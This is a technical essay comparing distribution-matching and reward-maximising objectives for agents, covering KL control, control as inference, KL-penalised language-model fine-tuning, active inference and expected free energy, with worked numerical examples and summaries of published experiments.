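Over several steps, the objective contains one such divergence per step, each conditional on what has happened so far. With a uniform prior τ(a), the agent maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, which is *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. Randomness in the world does not add to this objective. Hafner and colleagues point out that the designer loses some control over the preferences, because which states are likely under the target now depends on the world's dynamics as well as on the reward.

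**Reward times the agent's own distribution.** Set the target to exp(β r(x)) p(x), where p is the distribution the agent itself produces. Then

J = E[ln p(x) − β r(x) − ln p(x)] = −β E[r(x)]

and only plain expected reward is left. The algebra is correct, but this target moves whenever the policy does, so the agent isn't matching anything fixed. The result also requires leaving the target unnormalised. In the other three cases Z is a constant, whereas here it is E[exp(β r(x))], which depends on the policy. Dividing by it gives

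J = ln E[exp(β r(x))] − β E[r(x)]

which is zero whenever the reward is certain, however low it is. An agent minimising this proper divergence would be indifferent between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a guaranteed reward of 0. Expected reward therefore fits into the framework only through a "target" that is neither fixed nor a probability distribution, which is a weak sense of matching.

### One choice under different objectives

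Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A is certain to lead to a state with reward 1. Option B leads with equal probability to a state with reward 0 or one with reward 1.5, so its expected reward is 0.75. A reward maximiser always takes A.

Under KL control, A scores β, with no entropy term, and B scores 0.75β + ln 2. B is therefore better when β is below 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77. At β = 1, Z = e + 1 + e^1.5 ≈ 8.20, and the divergences are 1.104 for A and 0.661 for B.

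These figures apply when the agent must commit to one option. If it can randomise, taking A with probability q, the states have probabilities q, (1 − q)/2 and (1 − q)/2. For KL control, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives q/(1 − q) = exp(0.25β)/2. The maximum-entropy agent counts only the entropy of its choice, so its odds of taking A are exp(0.25β).

| β | KL control, one option only | KL control, share of A | Maximum entropy, share of A | Expected reward |
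|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 39% | 56% | A |
| 2.77 | tie | 50% | 67% | A |
| 10 | A | 86% | 92% | A |

The KL controller favours B because B can lead to either of two distinguishable states, not because of the possible reward of 1.5. B's score would be the same if both states were worth 0.75.

That makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the world. If A's state comes in two versions, with a lamp that is red or green at random, A gains the same ln 2 as B, and the KL controller prefers A at every β. The maximum-entropy agent has the corresponding problem with actions. If it gets a second button that does exactly what B does, its probability of choosing A at β = 1 falls from 56 to 39 per cent, though nothing it can achieve has changed. Neither change affects a reward maximiser. An entropy term makes sense only if there is a reason to count states or actions in a particular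 way, and a uniform prior doesn't provide one.

Todorov's passive dynamics can supply the reason. If the agent would passively drift into A or B equally often, its three states have passive probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Committing to either option gives a divergence of ln 2, so the options differ only in expected reward and A is better at every β. If the agent can randomise, it chooses A 56 per cent of the time at β = 1, as the maximum-entropy agent does. The two objectives agree because each state can be reached through only one option and the passive dynamics are those of an agent choosing at random. Todorov's controller, which sets the probabilities of the states directly, would put 0.50 on A's state, 0.41 on B's good state and 0.09 on B's bad one, which an agent facing a fixed lottery can't do.

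### Control as inference

*Control as inference* reaches the maximum-entropy target from a question about probabilities. It adds a yes-or-no *optimality variable* O to the agent's model at each time step. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, give its usual definition:

P(O = 1 | x, a) = exp(r(x, a))

The agent assumes that O equals 1 at every step and infers which actions are likely under that assumption. O is a device for putting the reward into Bayes' rule as though it were evidence, and nobody actually observes it.

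Since a probability can't exceed 1, the reward can't be positive. This doesn't restrict the designer if the reward has a maximum, because the designer can subtract that maximum from every reward. In the example, subtracting 1.5 from each reward gives −0.5 for A's state, and −1.5 and 0 for B's. The corresponding probabilities of optimality are 0.607, 0.223 and 1.

Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior over actions, the world's dynamics and exp(r):

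P(a, x | O = 1) ∝ τ(a) p(x | a) exp(r(x))

This is the third target with β = 1. To approximate it, the agent searches over policies while keeping the dynamics fixed at what it believes them to be. The dynamics then cancel, leaving the same objective as before, expected reward minus the divergence of the policy from its prior. Fixing the dynamics is a separate assumption. Without it, the agent would also infer that chance events will turn out in its favour. If states are hidden, Millidge and colleagues find one further term, which favours states that produce predictable observations.

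The action entropy makes the agent vary its actions, but only at random. At β = 1 it takes B 44 per cent of the time, however much it already knows about B. Millidge and colleagues (2021) derive control as inference from a bound on their evidence objective. They argue that control as inference does not favour informative outcomes because this objective lacks the entropy of outcomes.

### Fine-tuning a language model

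The passive-dynamics target now has a very common use. Developers often train a language model twice, first to predict text and then to produce text that earns a high reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty for its divergence from the original, or *reference*, model. With π for the model being trained, π₀ for the reference and c for the weight of the penalty, the objective is

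E[r(x)] − c KL(π ‖ π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising this is the same as bringing π close to a reweighted reference model:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/c) / Z

To check it, write out the divergence from π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(x)]/c + ln Z

Multiplying by −c and rearranging gives

E[r(x)] − c KL(π ‖ π₀) = c [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]

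Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states this exact form and traces the objective to Kappen's and Todorov's work on control. The equality holds for every π, so it also covers a model that can't reach π*. The reference model plays the part of the passive dynamics, and β is 1/c. (Both papers write β for the penalty itself, the inverse of the β used here.)

For example, a reference model answers a question wrongly 60 per cent of the time, gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With c = 0.5, each correct answer's weight is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39. The normalised probabilities are 0.169 for the wrong answer and 0.623 and 0.208 for the correct ones. With c = 0.1, the wrong answer's probability falls below one in ten thousand, and the correct ones have probabilities of about 0.75 and 0.25,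 still in the ratio of three to one.

Without a penalty, every mixture of the two correct answers earns a reward of 1, even always giving the same one. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy of yes-or-no rewards. Among these mixtures, a small penalty favours the *filtered model*, the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone makes a model repeat a few high-scoring texts. Generative Distributional Control matches a target using the divergence in the opposite direction, so it isn't equivalent to reward maximisation, but it gets comparable results. They also note that one can rewrite the penalised objective as the expected value of a single reward, r(x) + c ln π₀(x) − c ln π(x), but this reward contains the policy π, so it isn't an ordinary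 fixed reward.

They are right that the penalty does something a plain reward can't. It is less clear that matching a target preserves variety, because models trained with such penalties often lose it too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is often the cause. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, most of the target's probability can sit in a small region. In the formula for π*, when c = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratios, so a correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. A model that matched such a target perfectly would still look collapsed. GX-Chen and colleagues propose specifying a target with several peaks.

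Dymetman identifies a different problem, which arises when models can't reach the target. In his toy case, a reference model gives five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. One candidate model is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on the third answer. Their divergences from the reference are 0.441 and 1.223, so the second candidate scores higher when the penalty weight c is below 0.05 / 0.782 = 0.064. Lowering c past this point shifts the choice to the candidate further from the filtered model, even though it moves the target closer to that model.

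*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the expected reward, and treats the penalty as only opposing a pressure that the reward creates. Its alternative divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their reward. This account differs from the matching view partly in how it describes the objective, because the identity combines reward and penalty into one divergence. Both descriptions imply that a badly chosen c gives a narrow model.

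Without the penalty, the target moves with the model. For yes-or-no rewards, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe this target as the current model's distribution over its correct answers. If ρ is the model's chance of a correct answer, the divergence from this target to the model, with the target first, is −ln ρ. Unlike the normalised moving target above, this one gives a useful objective, since the divergence is zero only when every answer is correct. Ordinary reward maximisation is its first-order approximation. For a single question, the gradients of the two objectives point the model in the same direction, but the logarithm multiplies the gradient by 1/ρ, so a question the model gets right 10 per cent of the time gets five times the weight of one it gets right half the time.

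An ideal update would leave the proportions among correct answers unchanged, but real updates use a limited sample of answers, and Huang and colleagues show that the resulting noise can reduce their variety. In their simplest case, every answer earns a reward of 1, so the average change in the model's parameters is zero. The expected entropy of its answers still falls, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update. Since the next target comes from the new model, a lost answer isn't restored. A fixed reference model would at least keep it in the target.

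### Experiments on matching and maximising

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of matching. Their method trains a language model towards a target proportional to exp(βr) times the reference model, with β = 15, and learns an estimate of Z during training. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reward-based training methods. PPO learns a separate estimate of expected reward, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question. The maths scores below are average accuracies over six sets of problems. The programming scores are accuracies on LiveCodeBench, for which they trained a different 7-billion-parameter model.

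| Method | Maths, 32 billion parameters | Maths, 7 billion | Programming, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.7 | 23.0 | 30.7 |
| GRPO | 38.3 | 32.5 | 32.8 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| FlowRL | 48.4 | 35.6 | 37.4 |

When another language model scored the solutions for variety, FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's. But on the AMC 2023 competition problems, the smaller FlowRL model scores 54.5, against 64.5 for GRPO and 63.4 for PPO.

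FlowRL's target has the same form as the one implied by a KL penalty, and GRPO as Zhu and colleagues write it includes such a penalty. By the identity above, the two methods differ mainly in the strength of the penalty and in how they train towards the target, though Zhu and colleagues present the contrast as matching against maximising. FlowRL also corrects for some of its training answers coming from a slightly older version of the model, and without this correction the smaller model's maths average falls to 26.7, below both rivals. In addition, FlowRL divides log probabilities by the length of the answer. At the optimum this makes ln(π/π₀) equal to the length times (βr − ln Z), so the effective inverse temperature varies with answer length. The scores are good evidence for FlowRL as a training recipe but much weaker evidence for matching itself.

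FlowRL also puts the actual distribution first in the divergence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tried to approximate the other order. For each question, their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each a target share proportional to its exponentiated reward. It then adds the squared difference between these shares and the model's own to GRPO's objective. On hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, DMPO raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent with text and from 38.4 to 43.1 per cent with images. The gain in mathematics was 2.0 per cent. This comparison is cleaner because GRPO is one part of DMPO. However, the target covers only answers the model has just sampled, so DMPO can preserve a rare solution but can't restore one the model has stopped producing.

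Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, kept the filtered model as the target and varied the divergence. Their family of divergences runs from the KL divergence with the target first to the KL divergence with the actual distribution first. They could only approach the actual-first end, where any chance of a wrong answer makes the divergence infinite. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Models trained with divergences near the target-first end solved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each, and those trained near the actual-first end did best with a single attempt.

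Other experiments change the order of the distributions in the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), or with none, became less likely to solve a problem within several attempts. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, models trained with the usual penalty solved only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before training. Models trained with the reverse order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), kept several styles of solution. By contrast, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual order worked better in mathematics with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, probably because the reverse order kept more entropy than the task needed.

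The three-answer example suggests how both results can hold. Reversing the penalty changes the target distribution as well as how training approaches it. Instead of using the usual exponential, Huang and colleagues' formula for this case multiplies each reference probability by c/(λ − r), where λ is the number that makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1. With c = 0.1, λ is 1.042, and the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 / 1.042 = 0.058, compared with less than 0.0001 under the usual penalty. The correct answers stay in a ratio of three to one under both penalties. A reversed penalty of the same weight therefore preserves much more of the reference model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

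## One distribution as both belief and goal

A target distribution built from a reward expresses preferences. Proponents of active inference make a stronger claim, that the same distribution is also what the agent believes about its own life. A fish expects to be in water, and on this view its expectation and its desire are the same thing. Hafner and colleagues make the same claim about their target. If one distribution can serve as both belief and preference, an agent needs no separate reward.

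### From survival to value

The claim rests on the starting point of the free energy principle, that organisms survive only in a narrow range of states. In 2009 Friston and colleagues connected this with surprise by considering a population of similar agents whose states have settled into a stable distribution, which has low entropy because the range is narrow. They assumed that the share of agents in a given state at any moment equals the share of time each agent spends in that state over a long life. The entropy is then also the average surprise over a single life, and an agent keeps it low by avoiding sensations that are improbable for its kind.

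This argument uses two distributions. One describes where such agents actually spend their time, and the other is the model by which each agent judges what is improbable. Natural selection tends to make the two agree, since fish that expected to be on dry land would have left few descendants. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) goes further and identifies the first, the steady-state distribution, with the agent's preferences. This step seems unjustified, because a wild rabbit may have fleas for most of its life without wanting them.

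*What is value* draws the conclusion for decision theory: the value of a state is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model. For the occupant who expects warmth nine times in ten, warmth has a value of −0.105 and cold a value of −2.303. This is the exponential rule for targets read backwards, with β = 1. Friston, Adams and Montague offer it as a cure for a circularity. Theories of optimal behaviour hold that behaviour maximises value, and then define value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. If value is log probability, one can ask where the probabilities come from, and the answer runs from learning up through slower processes to evolution. (A reward theorist can tell the same story, with evolution shaping what an animal finds rewarding.)

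Their method for removing the cost function has two versions. In the first, the modeller uses the reward to solve the decision problem, then writes the resulting state changes into the agent's prior, so the agent itself needs no reward. The agent chooses the action whose next observation is most probable under that prior. In the heater example, the best policy leaves the heater on, so the prior makes the room warm at the next step with probability 0.9. Switching the heater on fulfils that expectation better than leaving it off, so the agent switches it on, as a reward maximiser would.

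The second version requires less work from the modeller, who specifies only the final state in the prior. The agent infers the actions that lead there. In the mountain-car problem, the agent had 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, five strengths of push, and a prior belief that it would end up parked on the hill. It inferred that it first had to back up the opposite slope.

### Moving a loss into a belief

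*What is value* supports the exchange of costs for beliefs with the *complete class theorem* from statistics. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The theorem states that any admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a loss function. The pair need not be unique, and the reason is simple. The best action a minimises

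Σ p(s) L(s, a)

where p(s) is the probability of state s and L(s, a) is the loss from taking a in that state. Multiply p(s) by any positive weight w(s), rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, and divide L(s, a) by the same w(s). Every action's total changes by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

The walker from the first section loses 4 units of utility by carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 6 by getting caught in the rain without it. If the chance of rain is 45 per cent, carrying it has an expected loss of 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 and leaving it has one of 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, so the walker carries it. A second walker minds the two mistakes equally but puts the chance of rain at 2.7 / (2.2 + 2.7), or about 55 per cent, and so carries it too. Their choices will still match after they hear the same weather forecast, because Bayes' rule multiplies both walkers' odds of rain by the same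 factor.

The difference between the two walkers shows when the stakes change. Suppose each buys a raincoat, which cuts the loss from getting caught in the rain to 2. The first walker still believes the chance of rain is 45 per cent and leaves the umbrella at home. The second has to lower the probability of rain from 55 to 29 per cent to do the same, despite having no new evidence about the weather.

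Learning also separates them. Suppose the second walker's 55 per cent rests on 20 remembered days, 11 of them wet, and that 45 of the next 100 days are wet. The estimate falls to 56 / 120, or 47 per cent, and the second walker stops carrying the umbrella, although getting wet is as unpleasant as ever. The new evidence has removed the preference along with the error. The walker could prevent this by learning an accurate rate of rain and adding the bias only when predicting tomorrow, but that again requires two distributions, only one of which changes with evidence.

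So the theorem gives less support than it appears to. It allows the loss to be moved into the prior, but it equally allows an accurate prior with everything else left in the loss. It also concerns facts that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as the weather, whereas the priors in active inference concern outcomes the agent brings about.

### Where the preference enters the model

Millidge and colleagues compared active inference with control as inference on exactly this point. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world accurate and attaches reward through the separate optimality variable. Active inference adds no variable. It biases the model itself, so that the agent predicts rewarding observations:

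p̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

Here o is an observation, and the tilde marks a biased distribution. Where the bias goes has a formal consequence. By Bayes' rule, with s for the hidden state,

ln p(o | s) = ln p(o) + ln [p(s | o) / p(s)]

If the preference replaces the whole likelihood p(o | s), the objective contains only the expected log preference, which is the expected reward. If it replaces only the prior p(o), the objective also contains a term whose average is the information gain. An agent with its preference in the prior therefore seeks informative observations, while an agent using control as inference does not.

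To confirm this, Millidge and colleagues built a variant of active inference with the preference in the likelihood. Its objective with hidden states is identical to that of control as inference with *visible* states. The variant loses a degree of freedom because its likelihood, which should describe what each state looks like, instead describes how good the state is. Control as inference with hidden states keeps both descriptions.

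Active inference gets directed exploration without an added bonus, but its model no longer predicts accurately, so the comparison doesn't favour either method. Millidge and colleagues suggest that agents might instead hold desired distributions over states, observations and actions together, which would give the designer the most freedom in specifying goals. The joint target of Hafner and colleagues is similar.

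### Wishful thinking

A biased model is harmless while it only ranks plans. If perception uses it as well, the bias gets into the agent's picture of the present. Suppose the room is in fact warm half the time, and the thermometer is right 90 per cent of the time. After a cold reading, the accurate belief that the room is warm is 0.10. Now let the preference for warmth take the place of the prior:

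| Prior probability of warmth | Belief that the room is warm after a cold reading |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (accurate) | 0.10 |
| 0.80 (mild preference) | 0.31 |
| 0.99 (strong preference) | 0.92 |

If one distribution is both belief and goal, an occupant who wants warmth strongly enough will conclude that the thermometer is wrong. A stronger preference then gives the occupant less reason to switch on the heater, when it should give more. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, count an optimism bias among the natural consequences of their formulation, and people do have such a bias. But a theory of action also has to explain why the bias usually stays small enough for people to notice that they are cold.

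The usual explanation for why an agent acts to fulfil a prediction instead of revising it is *precision*, the weight the agent gives to the prediction or to the evidence against it. Friston and colleagues illustrated this in 2009 with an agent whose model was a Lorenz attractor, a looping, never-repeating path from chaos theory. Left alone, everything in the agent's environment came to rest. The agent predicted that it would travel along the attractor, with a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so the evidence could barely change the prediction. The agent could remove the error only by acting, and it followed the loops even when an outside force pushed it off course.

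In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the senses. Suppose a hand rests 30 centimetres from a mug and the brain predicts that the hand is already there. If the prediction gets nine times the weight of the senses, the combined estimate puts the hand 27 centimetres along, though it hasn't moved. If the senses get nine times the weight, the estimate is 3 centimetres, and the prediction is too weak to cause a reach. Yet people can reach while watching where their hands are, and correct the movement when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which a person can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. They allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but argue that this can't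 be true of all of them.

Defenders have a good reply, that the working models use more than one distribution. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) scores a plan by the divergence between the outcomes the plan is likely to produce and the outcomes the agent desires. The distribution of likely outcomes depends on the present state and the plan, while the distribution of desired outcomes is "fixed" and does "not depend on sensory input". *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* accepts this distinction and identifies a part of the formal model that corresponds to the strength of desire.

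This solves the problem by giving up the strong form of the claim. An agent that compares a prediction with a preference has both, and calling the preference a "prior belief" doesn't make it respond to evidence as beliefs do. Hafner and colleagues reach a related conclusion mathematically. Bayesian inference ordinarily assumes that future inputs will follow the model. But if they already followed the target, the agent would have no reason to intervene, so the assumption must be dropped once the agent can influence its inputs. Beliefs and preferences still share a unit of measurement, since both enter the objective as log probabilities.

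The problem returns if the agent learns its target. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) present agents' ability to learn their own preferences over outcomes as an advantage. Suppose the occupant's preference starts as a tally of 9 warm days and 1 cold one, and each new day is added to it. If the heater then breaks for 90 days, the tally becomes 9 warm days and 91 cold ones, so the learned preference gives warmth a probability of only 9 per cent. When the heater works again, an agent that matches this target leaves the room cold on 91 days in 100.

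The agent has revised its goal to fit the world, and no term in the divergence penalises this. A larger starting tally would slow the change but not stop it. Something must be exempt from learning to prevent it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention the aversion to low blood sugar, which may be innate. Fixing that aversion in advance is sensible, but it works as a goal because evidence can't change it.

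### The dark room

The answer to the dark-room problem depends on what the model contains. Friston et al. reported in 2009 that colleagues invariably raised the problem, and replied that staying in a dark room was "a nice description of going to bed". Nobody can stay in bed indefinitely, because thirst and low blood sugar eventually bring surprising states. But steadily growing thirst is quite predictable, so it is surprising only to an agent whose model already makes thirst improbable.

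Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, put this dependence on the model at the centre of their answer. The paper is a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves from their average surprise under the agent's model. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.7 and darkness 0.3:

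| Where the animal lives | Entropy of its sensations | Average surprise under its model |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 0 | 1.204 |
| In the light 70 per cent of the time | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Always in the light | 0 | 0.357 |

The dark room has the lowest possible entropy but the highest surprise of the three, so this animal leaves. Cave-dwelling species have different models, so they stay. As with the thermometer, though, minimising average surprise alone leads to an extreme, which here is a permanently lit room.

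The information theorist argues that the claim that agents reduce surprise is a tautology if the model may contain anything. If the model contains only the frequencies of raw sensations, the claim has content, but it predicts that animals sit in the dark. The physicist accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and we call them fit because they survived. Only the animal's model can then explain why a particular animal leaves a particular room.

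*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that adding preferences to the model changes where free energy is lowest. Without preferences, the agent reaches the minimum when its model fits the world. With them, it must also obtain the sensations it prefers. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers whatever its own world model predicts with most confidence. Such an agent would stay in the region it already knows, which is a form of the dark-room problem. Changing a scaling parameter in the preferences makes the agent choose actions expected to improve its model instead. This answers the dark-room objection, but only by specifying the right preferences.

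### Specifying the preferences

Modellers often start from a reward. *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, for example, derives its prior by applying the exponential rule to the returns of the outcomes. Sajid and colleagues call the contrast between reward and prior preference "in one sense" a false distinction, since either can be read as the other.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tested how much the specification of prior preferences matters. The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which square they were on but had to learn where each move led. Each agent had 200 episodes of five steps and compared 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which reach the goal.

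The agents differed in their preferences. A *hard* preference put nearly all its probability on one square, while a *soft* one spread it according to distance from the goal. Some agents also received *goal shaping*, a separate preference for each step that marked out a route. Each of the four kinds had ten agents.

| Preference | With goal shaping | Without goal shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All agents succeed from episode 8 onwards | On the goal square 14.2% of the time |
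| Soft | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout | On the goal square 15% of the time |

An agent could be on the goal square for at most 20 per cent of its time, because the goal is four moves away and an episode has five steps. The difference between 15 and 14.2 per cent is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind. Shaping made the large difference, which is unsurprising because the designer has to solve the maze to specify a hard preference for every step.

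Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. Torresan and colleagues trace such failures to *risk*, the divergence from the states a plan is predicted to produce to the preferred ones. A small calculation shows the effect. Let a hard preference give the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, and apply it at all four steps after the start:

| Sequence of moves | Risk at each step | Total |
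|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal | 4.605, 4.605, 4.605, 0.083 | 13.90 |
| Known to miss it | 4.605 at every step | 18.42 |
| Never tried, so every square seems equally likely | 1.906 at every step | 7.62 |

The untried sequence has the lowest risk, although it may not lead to the goal. The divergence is lower when the predicted outcomes are spread out, and an agent that doesn't know where a sequence leads also predicts a spread of outcomes. Shaping with hard preferences removes this problem, and the marked route then has a risk of 0.083 at each step, or 0.33 in total.

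Torresan and colleagues also suggest softer preferences as a remedy, but these can't be sufficient in general, because even with a completely flat preference, a known route has a risk of ln 9 = 2.197 at each step and an unknown one has none. Two other features of the agents limited the damage. Uncertain sequences also raised the variational free energy, which counted against them, and the agents chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in which it came next. The flaw was also useful, since it led agents to try unfamiliar sequences and learn where they went.

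Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Soft goals correspond to frequent rewards, hard goals to rare ones, and goal shaping to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. Shaping also involves a familiar trade-off. The agents with hard preferences and shaping settled on a single route and learned less about the grid, while those without shaping made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. The agents without shaping might therefore cope better if a route were blocked, though the experiment didn't test this.

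## Expected free energy and how it differs from the joint divergence

Risk, the divergence that led the grid agents towards untried routes, is only part of the score that active inference gives a plan. The full score is the *expected free energy*, written G. For a given plan, let q(o, s) be the agent's forecast of the hidden state s and the observation o, and let p̃(o, s) be the target. Then

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

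where the average is over the forecast. A plan with several steps has one such term per step, and lower is better. G resembles a KL divergence, but its first logarithm covers only the state while its second covers the state and the observation.

### The two standard forms

Splitting the target into p̃(s) p̃(o | s) gives

G = KL[q(s) ‖ p̃(s)] − E[ln p̃(o | s)]

The first term is the risk. The second equals the *ambiguity*, E H[q(o | s)], if the target's likelihood p̃(o | s) matches the one the agent expects. Millidge and colleagues show that if the two likelihoods differ, G also includes the average divergence between them. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable observations remain once the state is known. It is 0 for a perfect thermometer, 0.325 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.693 for a display that reads warm or cold at random.

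Splitting the target the other way, into p̃(o) p̃(s | o), gives

G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[ln p̃(s | o) − ln q(s)]

If the target's posterior p̃(s | o) equals the agent's own posterior q(s | o), the subtracted average is the information gain, and G is the negative of the sum of information gain and expected log preference. People mean this form when they say that active inference balances curiosity against reward. If the posteriors differ, G is larger by the average divergence between them.

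Each form needs its own assumption, and the two assumptions rarely both hold. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prove that if a preference model and an ordinary model have the same likelihood and the same posterior, they must also have the same prior over states. For a plan, this means the forecast already equals the target, leaving nothing to improve. The proof divides by the likelihood, so it requires that every state can produce every observation. A perfect thermometer doesn't meet this condition, and with one both assumptions hold for any forecast. So when observations are noisy, the two forms are usually different objectives.

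### Three objectives with one target

The joint divergence J uses the same target, and so does a third quantity, the variational free energy averaged over future observations. Call it F̄:

J = E[ln q(o, s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s)]

F̄ = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Only the first logarithm changes. Expanding ln q(o, s) as ln q(s) + ln q(o | s) relates J to G, and the earlier split of J into average free energy and input entropy relates it to F̄:

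J = G − E H[q(o | s)] = F̄ − H[q(o)]

If the target's likelihood is accurate, G is risk plus ambiguity, which leaves J equal to the risk alone.

For example, suppose the room is warm 80 per cent of the time under the target distribution, and the agent can choose how often the room is actually warm. Its thermometer is right 90 per cent of the time in a warm room, but reads warm or cold at random in a cold one.

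| Share of time warm | J (risk) | Ambiguity | G | Observation entropy | F̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.380 | 0.389 | 0.440 | 0.448 |
| 0.89 | 0.029 | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.412 | 0.441 |
| 1.00 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.548 | 0.325 | 0.548 |

J is lowest at 80 per cent, G at about 85 and F̄ at about 89. An agent that minimises G heats the room more than its target requires because the thermometer works better when the room is warm.

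J and G can favour different plans only when some plans lead to noisier observations than others. If the thermometer were equally unreliable in both states, ambiguity would add the same constant to every plan, and both objectives would choose 80 per cent. As long as the agent can't change the likelihood, ambiguity works like a fixed reward of −H[q(o | s)] for being in state s. Multiplying each state's target probability by the exponential of that reward gives 0.8 × 0.723 = 0.578 for warm and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for cold. After normalising, the warm share is 0.85, which is the share that minimises G. So in this form G is the risk for a slightly different target, plus a constant.

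Papers use the name "expected free energy" for different quantities. In an appendix equation for the difference between the joint divergence and active inference, Hafner and colleagues use it for E[ln p(z | x) − ln τ(x, z)]. This is F̄, which Millidge and co-authors call the *free energy of the future*. Using the name for F̄ supports Hafner and colleagues' conclusion, reported earlier, that active inference maximises the probability of its inputs instead of matching a distribution. That is true of F̄. But if the agent observes the state perfectly, ambiguity is zero and the standard expected free energy, G, equals J, so an agent using G also matches its target.

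Their conclusion does apply to G in one case, where the only latent variables are model parameters and the agent already knows them. The agent then learns nothing about them from observations, so all of the observation entropy counts as ambiguity and G equals F̄. Whether active inference matches or maximises therefore depends on what the modeller includes in s.

### Where the information gain comes from

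The name "expected free energy" suggests that G is ordinary free energy, averaged over observations that haven't arrived yet. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, showed that it isn't. The natural extension of free energy into the future is F̄, and the identity above gives

G = F̄ − I(o; s)

where I(o; s), the mutual information between observation and state, is the information gain. G therefore includes a subtraction that F̄ doesn't supply.

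The difference comes from the complexity term in free energy. For an observation that has already arrived, this term sensibly penalises overreacting. Averaged over future observations, with the plan's own forecast as the prior, it becomes the information gain and enters F̄ with a plus sign. If two plans have the same expected accuracy, an agent that minimises F̄ therefore prefers the one from which it expects to learn less. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* concludes that exploration doesn't follow from minimising free energy into the future, and proposes the joint divergence as a better-founded objective.

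A choice between instruments shows how much depends on the exact formula. The room is warm half the time, which matches the target. The agent can't change that, but it can choose which display to read. In the columns for J, F̄ and the first version of G, the target includes an accurate likelihood for each display. The last column uses the form of G with information gain and a flat preference over readings.

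| Display | Information gain | J | F̄ | G, preferences over states | G, preferences over readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect thermometer | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Stuck on "warm" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

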